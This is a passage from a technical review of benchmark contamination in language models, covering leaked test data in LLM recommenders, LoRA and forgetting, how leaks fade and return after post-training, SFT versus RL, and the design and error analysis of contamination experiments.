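Zhang and colleagues checked whether the in-domain gain came from memorisation by splitting the test interactions into leaked and unleaked ones. BinLLM's AUC on MovieLens-1M rose by 29.3% on the leaked interactions, to 0.959, but by only 2.6% on the unleaked ones, to 0.756. The clean recommender scored about 0.74 on both groups, so the leaked interactions weren't easier to begin with. On Amazon-Book, the gains were 11.1% on leaked interactions and 1.0% on unleaked ones.

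In one case study, the models scored films for someone who had watched the first two *Star Wars* films. The clean model ranked *Raiders of the Lost Ark* (0.82) just above *Return of the Jedi* (0.79), the correct answer. The contaminated model reversed the order, giving *Return of the Jedi* 0.99 and *Raiders* 0.12. This example is weaker evidence than the split, because the third film in a series is an obvious recommendation after the first two.

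The split is good evidence of memorisation, but it is hard to reconcile with the overall gain. With only the in-domain leak, BinLLM's overall AUC reportedly rose by 14.6%, to 0.846. A 29% gain on a tenth of the test interactions and a 3% gain on the rest would average to about 5%. But overall AUC isn't an average of the groups' AUCs, as Ana and Ben showed. It also depends on comparisons between groups, which a leak may improve.

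Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the exact formula. If p is the share of positive examples that are seen and q the share of negative ones, then

AUC = pq · A_ss + (1 − p)(1 − q) · A_uu + p(1 − q) · A_su + (1 − p)q · A_us

A_ss is the AUC within the seen group, and A_uu is the AUC within the unseen group. A_su compares seen positives with unseen negatives, and A_us compares unseen positives with seen negatives.

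With p = q = 0.1, the seen group contributes 0.01 × 0.959 to the overall AUC and the unseen group contributes 0.81 × 0.756, for a total of about 0.62. Comparisons between the groups have a total weight of 0.18, so even if the contaminated model got all of them right, the overall AUC would be only 0.80, a gain of 8.6%.

To reach 0.846, the model would need to have seen at least 21% of both the positives and the negatives, again assuming that every comparison between the groups is correct. Zhang and colleagues drew new samples for some of their comparisons and say that readers shouldn't compare absolute values across them. But another random 10% of a million interactions would contain almost the same share of the test data. Either the leak exposed far more of the test than its size suggests, or at least one of the figures is wrong. The split still supports memorisation as the main cause of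 the gain, but the 14.6% does not reliably measure the size of the gain.

### Missing controls

The clean model gets no extra training to match the contaminated one. This matters most for the out-of-domain result, because none of the leaked data there come from the film benchmark. That result shows how a large amount of narrow training affects a recommender, through the same interference between tasks that affects models trained on benchmarks.

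The in-domain condition needs its own control because about 70% of the leaked film interactions should come from the benchmark's training split, so they also give the model extra practice at the task. Training a model on 100,000 interactions from that split alone would show how much this practice improves performance without any test answers. The small gain on unseen interactions suggests the practice helps little.

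The out-of-domain set is also six times as large, so the loss from its 600,000 records and the gain from the other set's 100,000 don't show which kind of data has the stronger effect per record. Equal amounts would make that comparison possible.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary over repeated runs, and an identical pair of results casts doubt on the scores they do report. On MovieLens-1M, BinLLM has an AUC of 0.7823 and a per-user AUC of 0.7345 both with 10% in-domain and 60% out-of-domain data and with 25% in-domain and 45% out-of-domain data. Two independent training runs on different mixtures would almost never agree to four decimal places on both measures. A copying error or a reused run is more likely, so it is unclear how a larger in-domain share affected BinLLM.

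The supposedly clean models may also be contaminated. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) tested nine GPT and Llama models on MovieLens-1M, and all of them reproduced some of it. Given a film's ID number, GPT-4o returned the exact title for 81% of the films, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.7%. The models also correctly continued between 2% and 9% of the interaction records. The nine included Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which Zhang and colleagues used as clean base models, but not Vicuna.

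Later work on smaller models makes this less clear. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for better prompts. With these prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama returned up to 26% of the film records, compared with 2.7% in the earlier work. But it returned less than 0.1% of the user and rating records, whereas Di Palma and colleagues had reported 13% of the users and 6% of the interactions for the same model. Film titles alone don't show which users liked which films, but if the base models had memorised test interactions, the difference between clean and contaminated recommenders would probably understate the effect of a leak.

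### LoRA as a stand-in for full training

Zhang and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound on the harm from a leak that reaches all of a model's weights. Their argument begins with a correct observation. Full training can reach any weights that LoRA can reach, and many others, so the best fit to the leaked data can't be worse:

min L_leak(W + ΔW) ≤ min L_leak(W + (α/r)BA)

The left side allows any change ΔW to the weights, and the right side allows only changes of rank r. Zhang and colleagues infer that full training would cause more memorisation, and therefore larger spurious gains and larger out-of-domain losses.

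The part about memorisation has some support. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that models memorise much less of their fine-tuning data with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

The part about losses doesn't follow, because the inequality concerns only the leaked data. The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting gives a counterexample. Unrestricted training on its leaked item moved the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and left the prediction at (0, 1) correct. If the weights can only move in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and training stops at (1.6, 1.8), the model predicts 1.6 for the leaked item instead of 2, so it fits the leak less well. But its prediction at (0, 1) is now wrong, at 1.8 instead of 1. LoRA restricts the rank of the change and doesn't fix its direction in advance, but the same objection applies.

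Freezing the base weights does not rule out catastrophic forgetting as an explanation for the changes, although Zhang and colleagues say it does. The model computes its answers with the sum W + (α/r)BA, not with W alone. Freezing W only lets someone recover the original model by removing the LoRA matrices.

In experiments, LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, then measured its average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. After instruction tuning on code, accuracy fell to 41.4% with full fine-tuning, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. After training on mathematics, the two methods were nearly equal, at 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for LoRA at rank 256.

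Some of this protection comes from learning less of the new tasks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (a 2026 paper) reports five runs in which BERT, a small Google model from 2018, learned several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned models still had higher average accuracy at the end, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

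A model can forget as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning when it learns as much. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned almost exactly the same number of new answers with either method. It forgot 21.4% of its earlier correct answers on MMLU with full fine-tuning and 20.1% with LoRA. On MedQA, a medical exam, it forgot slightly more with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports comparable forgetting with the two methods.

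LoRA can also do worse than full fine-tuning. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a model did significantly worse with LoRA on two programming benchmarks after nine passes through its training data. The LoRA settings, rank 8 and α = 16, were the same as Zhang and colleagues'.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods did equally well on the new task. But LoRA forgot more at high learning rates and when a model learned six tasks one after another. The six-task result conflicts with the BERT experiment and is relevant to recommenders such as TALLRec, which train the contaminated model again.

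Shuttleworth and colleagues' explanation also undermines a second argument for the lower bound. Zhang and colleagues claim that the LoRA update is the largest part of the update that full fine-tuning would make, with minor noise removed. When Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the trained weights, they found that LoRA had added strong new directions nearly unrelated to any in the original model, and full fine-tuning had not. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, weakening the strongest of these directions in each weight matrix undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.1%. So LoRA can cause some harm in a way that full fine-tuning doesn't.

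Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning produced changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. Zhang and colleagues' records are more repetitive than code or mathematics and may need only changes of lower rank, but Zhang and colleagues assume this without measuring it.

A leak in pretraining could easily do less harm than these experiments show, which is a reason to doubt the lower bound. In the LoRA stage, the contaminated models trained only on recommendation records, whereas a real pretraining corpus would dilute such records with trillions of tokens of other text.

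### When rankings flip

The size of each effect is uncertain, but all three recommenders show a large contrast between in-domain and out-of-domain data. Scores rise after training beforehand on the benchmark's own interactions and fall after training on a lot of differently formatted records. The Epinions result suggests that unrelated data can be nearly harmless if the format matches.

Because the recommenders respond by different amounts, their ranking changes too. BinLLM is the best of the three when the model is clean. After the in-domain leak, TALLRec moves from last to first, going from 0.03 behind BinLLM to 0.03 ahead of it. After out-of-domain training, CoLLM-MF comes first, but it leads BinLLM by only 0.01. Without repeated runs, that lead could be noise.

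Zhang and colleagues speculate that collaborative information makes a recommender less dependent on the language model, and so less sensitive to what that model has memorised. This fits the table, where TALLRec's results move the most in both directions.

The ranking of base models can change in the same way. On films, Vicuna 7B is the weakest of the four models without leaked data. After training on the mixed leak, its score is within about 0.001 of that of Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times its size. On books, the same kind of leak doesn't change the order of the four.

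Researchers often compare recommendation methods by building them all on one base model. In these experiments, sharing the model didn't cancel out the effect of a leak, and the method that relied most on the language model gained the most from it.

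## What later training does to a leak

Most of the experiments so far tested a model soon after it had trained on the leak. Accidental leaks often happen earlier, during pretraining. The developer then trains the model on billions or trillions more tokens and finishes with SFT, RL or both. The effect of the leak may fade before anyone publishes a score, though the final stages of training can bring part of it back.

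### How a leak fades

Bordt and colleagues measured how the advantage from leaked questions fades in a model with 124 million parameters. They counted training in units of 20 tokens per parameter, or about 2.5 billion tokens for this model. They inserted benchmark questions during the second unit and then continued training on fresh web text. One unit later, the model was still more accurate on the leaked questions than on unseen ones, regardless of how often the leaked questions had been repeated. After five units the difference had disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* repeats the experiment and again finds a lot of forgetting, but a statistically significant effect remained for questions seen 144 times.

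For later training to erase the effect of a leak, the text has to be new. When Bordt and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting levelled off before the effect was gone. Leaked questions also had a larger effect on the final model when their copies were spread evenly through training than when they were concentrated near the beginning or the end.

Larger models also forget leaked questions as training continues. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, and trained it on four copies of every question from four multiple-choice benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose by 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as a 1-billion-parameter version, which matches the ratio of their exact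 sizes.

One cause of the forgetting is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the share of an update from step t₁ that is still directly present at step t₂ is

w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_nλ)

with one factor for each of the n steps in between. For example, with γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of the update, and 100,000 steps keep about 5%. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models forgot leaked questions faster than this formula predicts. They therefore use it to estimate the least that a large model forgets. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate is rough, because an early update also influences every update after it.

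Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found that leaks faded less completely. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and inserted up to 100 copies of translation tests from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. In the 8-billion-parameter model, an early leak of 100 copies produced a spike of about 70 BLEU in German-to-English translation, which fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. The paper reports that the largest final inflation was about 30 points for this model and about 9 for the smaller one, so the figures of 70 and 40 seem to be scores rather than gains.

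The two results are easier to reconcile if we count tokens per parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 325 billion tokens is only two of Bordt and colleagues' units, and the model saw less than one and a half units after the early leak. The 124-million-parameter model needed up to five units to forget leaked data.

Kocyigit and colleagues also found that copies spread evenly through pretraining inflated the final score most. This is worrying because developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, which makes an accidental leak likely to be spread out. Pairing each sentence with its translation in the exact prompt of the test caused more inflation than inserting the two texts separately. Little of the gain reflected better translation. The average improvement was up to 26 points larger on the WMT 2023 tests than on the WMT 2024 tests, which the models had not seen. These results come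 from one random starting point and one ordering of the data for each model size.

### The gap returns after post-training

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tracked the effects of a leak through the stages after pretraining. They started with four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They trained two copies of each on a further 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics problems and code. For the contaminated copy, they scattered the GSM8K and MBPP test sets, repeated five times, through the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained each copy with either SFT or GRPO, for about the same number of update steps, on the benchmarks' separate training problems, which included no leaked data.

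Just after the leak, the contaminated copy of Qwen2.5 1.5B scored well above the clean one, especially on MBPP. After 25 billion tokens of later training, the gap had closed. A developer comparing the two at this point would have concluded that the leak did no lasting harm to the evaluation.

The gap reopened after post-training. It exceeded 2 points on both benchmarks for every model tested, except the smallest Qwen model after SFT on GSM8K. That model had the largest gap after GRPO, about 4 points. In the other models, SFT opened a larger gap than GRPO did. Kocyigit and Yildirim left the smaller models out of the MBPP comparison because those models' scores were too noisy.

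To see whether the contaminated models had really improved, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested them on GSM-Plus, for mathematics, and HumanEval, for programming.

| Stage | Gap on leaked benchmarks | Gap on GSM-Plus and HumanEval | Excess gap on GSM8K over GSM-Plus, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Near zero | Near zero | Larger |
| After SFT | Usually above 2 points | Almost unchanged | Larger |
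| After GRPO | Above 2 points, up to about 4 | Positive but smaller | Smaller, even negative |

SFT widened the gap between contaminated and clean models only on the leaked benchmarks, so the gain was spurious. GRPO also gave the contaminated models an advantage on the other two benchmarks. This difference between SFT and GRPO grew with model size. In larger models, the extra gain was more specific to GSM8K after SFT and less specific to it after GRPO.

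Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the later pretraining hid the leaked information without erasing it. Other work makes this plausible. Palit and colleagues restored facts that a pretrained language model had apparently forgotten by removing a single direction from each weight update. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that some email addresses a model had stopped reproducing became extractable again after it trained on text that shared runs of tokens with them.

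GSM8K's training problems resemble its test problems in style and layout, so training on them may be an especially good way to revive a leak's effects. Kocyigit and Yildirim didn't test post-training on broader data, which most released models receive. Their result doesn't conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that SFT harms heavily contaminated small models, because that harm appeared only above 10 copies.

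Hidden information may not last indefinitely. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version with some rules deleted. When the networks trained on the original grammar again, they relearned many of the deleted rules much faster than an untrained network could. This advantage disappeared after long enough training on the reduced grammar. A leak might therefore be harder to revive after trillions of tokens of further training than after 23 billion.

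Inflation from a leak during SFT has less time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such a leak inflated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores by an average of about 9 points across six benchmarks, and 5 points remained after GRPO on clean data.

### Why GRPO might spread the gain

Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that, besides supplying answers, the leak helped because its worked examples were high quality and used exactly the same prompt as the evaluation. The earlier translation experiments support the idea that the prompt matters.

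The prompt formats used in the mathematics training suggest why a familiar prompt would matter more after GRPO. The SFT examples used the evaluation format, a question followed by an instruction to think step by step, so the clean model learned it too. GRPO used a different format, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. Of the two GRPO models, only the contaminated one had been trained on the evaluation prompt during the experiment. That training could help with any questions in the same prompt, including those in GSM-Plus.

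This explanation also has a gap. The contaminated model had already practiced with the evaluation prompt before GRPO, yet it did no better than the clean model at that stage. If the explanation is right, the benefit of that practice must have faded and then returned with the rest of the leak's effect. A third copy of each model could settle the question. It would train on as many GSM8K *training* problems as the contaminated copy had test problems, in the evaluation prompt and at the same stage. If GRPO then raised its GSM-Plus score just as much, the gain would have come from practice and not from the test items.

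### How far to trust gaps of 2 to 4 points

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and MBPP has 500. At about 50% accuracy, the 95% error bars that Kocyigit and Yildirim use would extend nearly 4 points either side of a GSM8K gap and about 6 points either side of an MBPP gap. Most of the gaps are smaller than that. The error bars may be somewhat too wide, because they don't account for both models answering the same questions. But they also leave out the variation between training runs, and Kocyigit and Yildirim report no repeated runs that would show how large that variation is.

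The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gap. On GSM8K, seven of the eight gaps after post-training exceed 2 points, which would be very unlikely if each were independent noise. But they aren't fully independent, because SFT and GRPO started from the same four pairs of pretrained models. If pretraining happened to leave a contaminated copy slightly better prepared, both of its gaps would be too large. The evidence for a trend with model size is weaker still, since each model family has only two sizes.

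GSM-Plus is also a poor test of whether a gain is general, because it consists of edited GSM8K questions. *GSM-Plus* (2024) reports that many of 25 prominent models failed on edited versions of problems they had solved, so the edits do make recall harder, but a partly remembered solution can still help. If a model half remembers the solution to the bakery problem and the edited version has 96 rolls instead of 84, it can follow the remembered steps, dividing 96 by 6 and multiplying by 3. A gain on GSM-Plus could therefore come from the leaked items themselves. This possibility weakens the evidence that GRPO produced general improvement, and makes it more striking that SFT produced almost no gain on GSM-Plus.

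Recall does not easily explain the negative values in larger GRPO models, where the contaminated copy gained more on the edited questions than on the leaked originals. Either those models learned something general or the difference is noise. HumanEval would be a better test because it wasn't made from a leaked benchmark, but its 164 problems are too few to measure gaps this small.

The supposedly clean Qwen2.5 checkpoints may also have been trained on test data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included widely used mathematics benchmarks, including a subset of MATH. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Baidu's recent ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which wrote out 80% of GSM8K's test questions and their answers when none of that text was in its input. Three other base models did this for about 5% or less. If Qwen2.5's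 pretraining data also included GSM8K, training on five more copies would have had less effect, and the measured gaps would understate the effect of a first leak.

### Whether SFT memorises and RL generalises

Kocyigit and Yildirim say their findings fit a broader claim by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with one rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The table shows the success rate in percent under the changed rules, which for navigation is the share of correct steps.

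| Task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

SFT made the model worse here than it was before. Some of the loss may come from answer format, since a model that has learned to answer "north" or "southeast" every time will fail when the task calls for "left", even if it can work out the correct direction. The RL model had also been through SFT first, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to make its output format stable.

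Later work traces much of the difference between SFT and RL to how researchers set up SFT. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) blame fixed prompts. When they varied the training instructions and included worked reasoning, SFT matched or surpassed RL on their benchmarks.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead identifies a flaw in the training objective. SFT minimises −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The slope of −ln p is −1/p, so a token with a probability of 0.01 counts about 90 times as heavily as one with a probability of 0.9, and unfamiliar answers can cause large changes to the model. Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by its probability, which cancels the 1/p factor, and report better generalisation on several benchmarks.

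Supervised fine-tuning can appear not to generalise to other tasks if training stops too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had gained little on other kinds of task and had got worse at some. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

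Ren and colleagues' results also depended on the data and the model. SFT on lower-quality mathematics solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models gained little or got worse. The successful training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Even Countdown puzzles helped when they came with long worked reasoning, raising the programming score to 43.8%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT on Countdown lowered a Llama model's performance on other tasks by 36 points. The two results don't contradict each other, because the groups used different models and different kinds of solution, but neither can be generalized to all SFT.

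The most recent objection is that RL gets more data than SFT. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RL in their set-up generates eight answers to every question, while SFT normally trains on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per question did worse. SFT came close to RL when they gave it as many correct answers as RL had produced (about 39,000), and matched RL when they added the incorrect answers too (about 138,000 in total).

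SFT on answers from a mixture of sources did better than RL. But 90% of the answers in the best mixture came from a model that had already been through RL, so the result doesn't show that a developer can skip RL. Answer format also affects these averages. After SFT on one answer per question from a larger Qwen model, the trained model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. That is far below the score expected from guessing, so the scoring software probably couldn't read many of its answers.

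Hou and colleagues' objection applies to the leak experiment. Kocyigit and Yildirim matched SFT and GRPO by the number of update steps, but GRPO on GSM8K generated 16 answers to each question, while SFT trained on a single reference solution. The wider gain after GRPO may come from the number and variety of answers rather than from RL itself. None of the papers in this dispute involved training on leaked test items, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Repeating the SFT stage on the contaminated models with 16 answers per question would test whether the answers explain the gain.

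## Measuring both effects with a clean and a contaminated copy

None of the experiments so far had every comparison needed to separate inflation from damage. Zhou and colleagues had no copy trained on other narrow data, and Kocyigit and Yildirim had no copy that practised on problems from outside the test. To isolate both effects, an experimenter needs three copies of one model and must test each at all five distances from the leak.

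### Three copies of one model

The copies start from the same checkpoint and train for the same number of steps, mostly on the same ordinary text. They differ only in what fills a small share of the training data:

- The clean copy gets more ordinary text.
- The control gets problems of the same form as the leaked ones, written by other people and absent from every test.
- The contaminated copy gets half of the benchmark's items.

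For the imaginary arithmetic benchmark, the control would train on newly written word problems with short worked solutions, which should match the leaked items in number, length, answer format and repetitions. If the problems came from the benchmark's training split, the control would also learn the benchmark's style, so comparing it with the contaminated copy would measure only the effect of the test items.

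The experimenter should choose the leaked half at random. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues similarly chose at random how many times to copy each test item into the training data, and left some items out so that they stayed unseen. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same models to simulate leaks that mostly affect hard items. Dropping the leaked items then leaves an easier test, so the score on the remaining items is too high.

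Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, use the term "causal analysis" for experiments that train a model on deliberately leaked test data, and they note that these experiments are expensive for large models. Fine-tuning costs less than pretraining from scratch, but it shows less clearly how a leak scattered through pretraining data affects a model.

### Splitting a 24-point gain

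Let S(d) be a copy's score at distance d. The contamination gap at that distance is

Δ(d) = S_contaminated(d) − S_clean(d)

The scores in this example are invented.

| Test items | Clean | Control | Contaminated | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 60 | 64 | 84 | +24 |
| Reworded seen | 60 | 64 | 78 | +18 |
| Unseen, same benchmark | 60 | 64 | 70 | +10 |
| Sister benchmark | 55 | 58 | 58 | +3 |
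| Unrelated task | 70 | 63 | 62 | −8 |

The headline gain is the 24 points on seen items. It splits into three parts:

Δ(seen) = [Δ(seen) − Δ(unseen)] + [Δ(unseen) − Δ(sister)] + Δ(sister)

The first bracket is recall, worth 14 points. Rewording the questions removes six of those points, so they depend on the exact wording. The second bracket is benchmark-specific learning, worth 7 points, and the last term is transfer, worth 3. The 8-point loss on the unrelated task is separate from these 24 points, and no score on the leaked benchmark would show it.

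The control shows how much of each part needed a leak at all.

| Part | Total | Control minus clean | Contaminated minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Benchmark-specific learning | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Transfer | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Change on the unrelated task | −8 | −7 | −1 |

Training on practice problems that weren't leaked from the test would have produced all the transfer and nearly all the loss on other tasks. Without the control, an experimenter would have attributed the whole 8-point loss to the leak, when the leak caused only 1 point of it.

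How much of the 24 points counts as inflation depends on what the score is for. Wei and colleagues, in the simulation paper, treat spillover to unseen items as ordinary generalisation, so they would subtract only the 14 points of recall. Someone measuring the model's general arithmetic ability would subtract 21 points.

The split also assumes that a point on one test is equivalent to a point on another, and that Δ(sister) reflects only transfer. A sister score that gained 6 points from transfer and lost 3 to forgetting would look the same as one that gained 3 from transfer alone.

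### Reading the gap difference

Kocyigit and Yildirim summarise their results with the contamination-gap difference:

D = Δ(leaked benchmark) − Δ(sister benchmark)

In the example, D is 24 − 3 = 21 on the seen items. A loss on the sister benchmark raises D as much as an equal gain on the leaked one, so a positive D is easy to misread as inflation.

| Gap on leaked benchmark | Gap on sister benchmark | D | Likely meaning |
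|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | 0 | +8 | Inflated score, same ability |
| 0 | −8 | +8 | Worse model, with its loss hidden on the leaked benchmark |
| +4 | −4 | +8 | Some inflation and some damage |
| +16 | +8 | +8 | Half the gain carried over |
| +8 | +8 | 0 | General improvement, or both benchmarks leaked |
| −8 | −8 | 0 | General loss |

Anyone who publishes D should therefore publish both gaps with it. Each gap is still a net figure, so the contaminated copy in the second row may have gained 8 points from recall and lost 8 to forgetting. Comparing seen with unseen items would reveal this, since only the seen ones benefit from recall.

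The sister benchmark's questions also need to be independent of the leaked ones. *GSM-Plus* consists of edited GSM8K questions, so some recall of GSM8K answers can be mistaken for transfer and make D too small.

### Error bars for a gap

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, this is 1.35 points. If the two copies' errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be

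±1.96 × √(1.35² + 1.35²) ≈ ±3.7 points

D combines four scores, so its interval is wider. The interval is about ±12 points if the leaked benchmark is MBPP (500 items), the sister benchmark is HumanEval (164 items) and every score is 60%.

Both copies answer the same questions, though, and tend to find the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them question by question. If ρ is the correlation between the two copies' scores on individual questions, the standard error of the gap is

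SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ · SE₁ · SE₂)

With ρ = 0.5, the GSM8K interval narrows from ±3.7 to ±2.6 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error of a difference is usually about the same as the error of one model's score, as it is when ρ = 0.5. Copies of one model may agree more often than a typical pair, which would narrow the interval further.

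The calculation needs only the number of questions that each copy alone gets right. Suppose that number is 180 for the contaminated copy and 140 for the clean copy, out of GSM8K's 1,319 questions. The gap is 40/1,319, or 3.0 points, and its standard error is about √(180 + 140)/1,319, or 1.4 points. The gap is therefore 2.2 standard errors from zero, which passes the usual 5% test but would have failed with the unpaired interval.

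Randomness in the answers also adds noise, which an evaluator can reduce by averaging over several sampled answers to each question. For two typical models on HumanEval, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce this noise, because doing so can change the average score. It can also change how much leaked data a model recalls, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that recall depends on temperature.

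A statistically non-significant gap doesn't show that there was no damage. If the gap on an unrelated task is −0.5 with an interval of ±2.6, a 3-point loss is still possible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which researchers set in advance the largest change that counts as no change. By that standard, an experimenter who sets the limit at 2 points can claim "no loss" only if the interval excludes larger losses.

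The standard error is larger when questions come in groups. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *GSM-Plus* has several variants of each GSM8K question, so its standard error also needs to be adjusted for grouping.

### Why one training run is not enough

Pairing cannot remove chance differences between training runs. If an unlucky run leaves the clean copy worse at everything, a paired test will correctly find that the two copies differ, but the leak won't be the reason.

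In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial LoRA weights and the order of the data. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured, so they withdrew conclusions they had already written up.

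If σ is the standard deviation between runs, detecting a true gap Δ nine times out of ten takes about

R = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

runs of each copy. With their σ of 4.4 points, a 6.3-point effect needs about 11 runs and a 3.2-point effect about 40. But three runs say little about σ, and their own 95% interval for it extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Other set-ups are much steadier. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, where the models averaged 70%, and 1.1 points on HumanEval. They kept the order of the data fixed, which may explain part of the contrast. For fine-tuning, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 over five seeds on COPA, a small common-sense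 test, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Experimenters therefore have to measure σ in their own set-up rather than take it from another paper.

With R runs of each copy, the standard error of the average gap is roughly √(SE_items² + 2σ²/R). With the paired GSM8K error of 1.35 points and an assumed σ of 1.5, one run of each copy gives an interval of ±4.9 points. Ten times as many questions would narrow it to ±4.2, while five runs of each copy would narrow it to ±3.2.

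A simple first check, which needs only one more training run, is to train a second clean copy with a new seed and compare its score with the first's. If the two clean copies differ by 3 points, a 3-point gap between one clean copy and one contaminated copy is very weak evidence that contamination had an effect.

### Percentages, floors and ceilings

Suppose a leak raises the score on the leaked benchmark from 40% to 48% and on its sister benchmark from 20% to 25%. The leaked benchmark gained more in percentage points (8 versus 5), but the sister gained more in relative terms (25% versus 20%), so the sign of D depends on which measure is used. Both calculations are valid, but readers can check which one the experimenter chose only if the raw scores are also reported.

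Scores close to guessing have little room to fall. On a four-option test, a model that scores 28% may know the answers to only 4% of the questions and guess the rest. Harmon and colleagues treat that 4% as the most it could forget, and forgetting all of it would lower the score by only 3 points, to 25%. Changing the scoring format can sometimes raise a model's score further above chance. Madaan and colleagues' models averaged 25.9% on standard MMLU and 37.5% when scored on the text of each answer instead of its letter.

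They also found that probabilities were less noisy than right-or-wrong marks, so probabilities could reveal small losses on the sister benchmark or an unrelated task. But they are a poor measure of ability on the leaked items, because a high probability may mean only that the model has seen the text.

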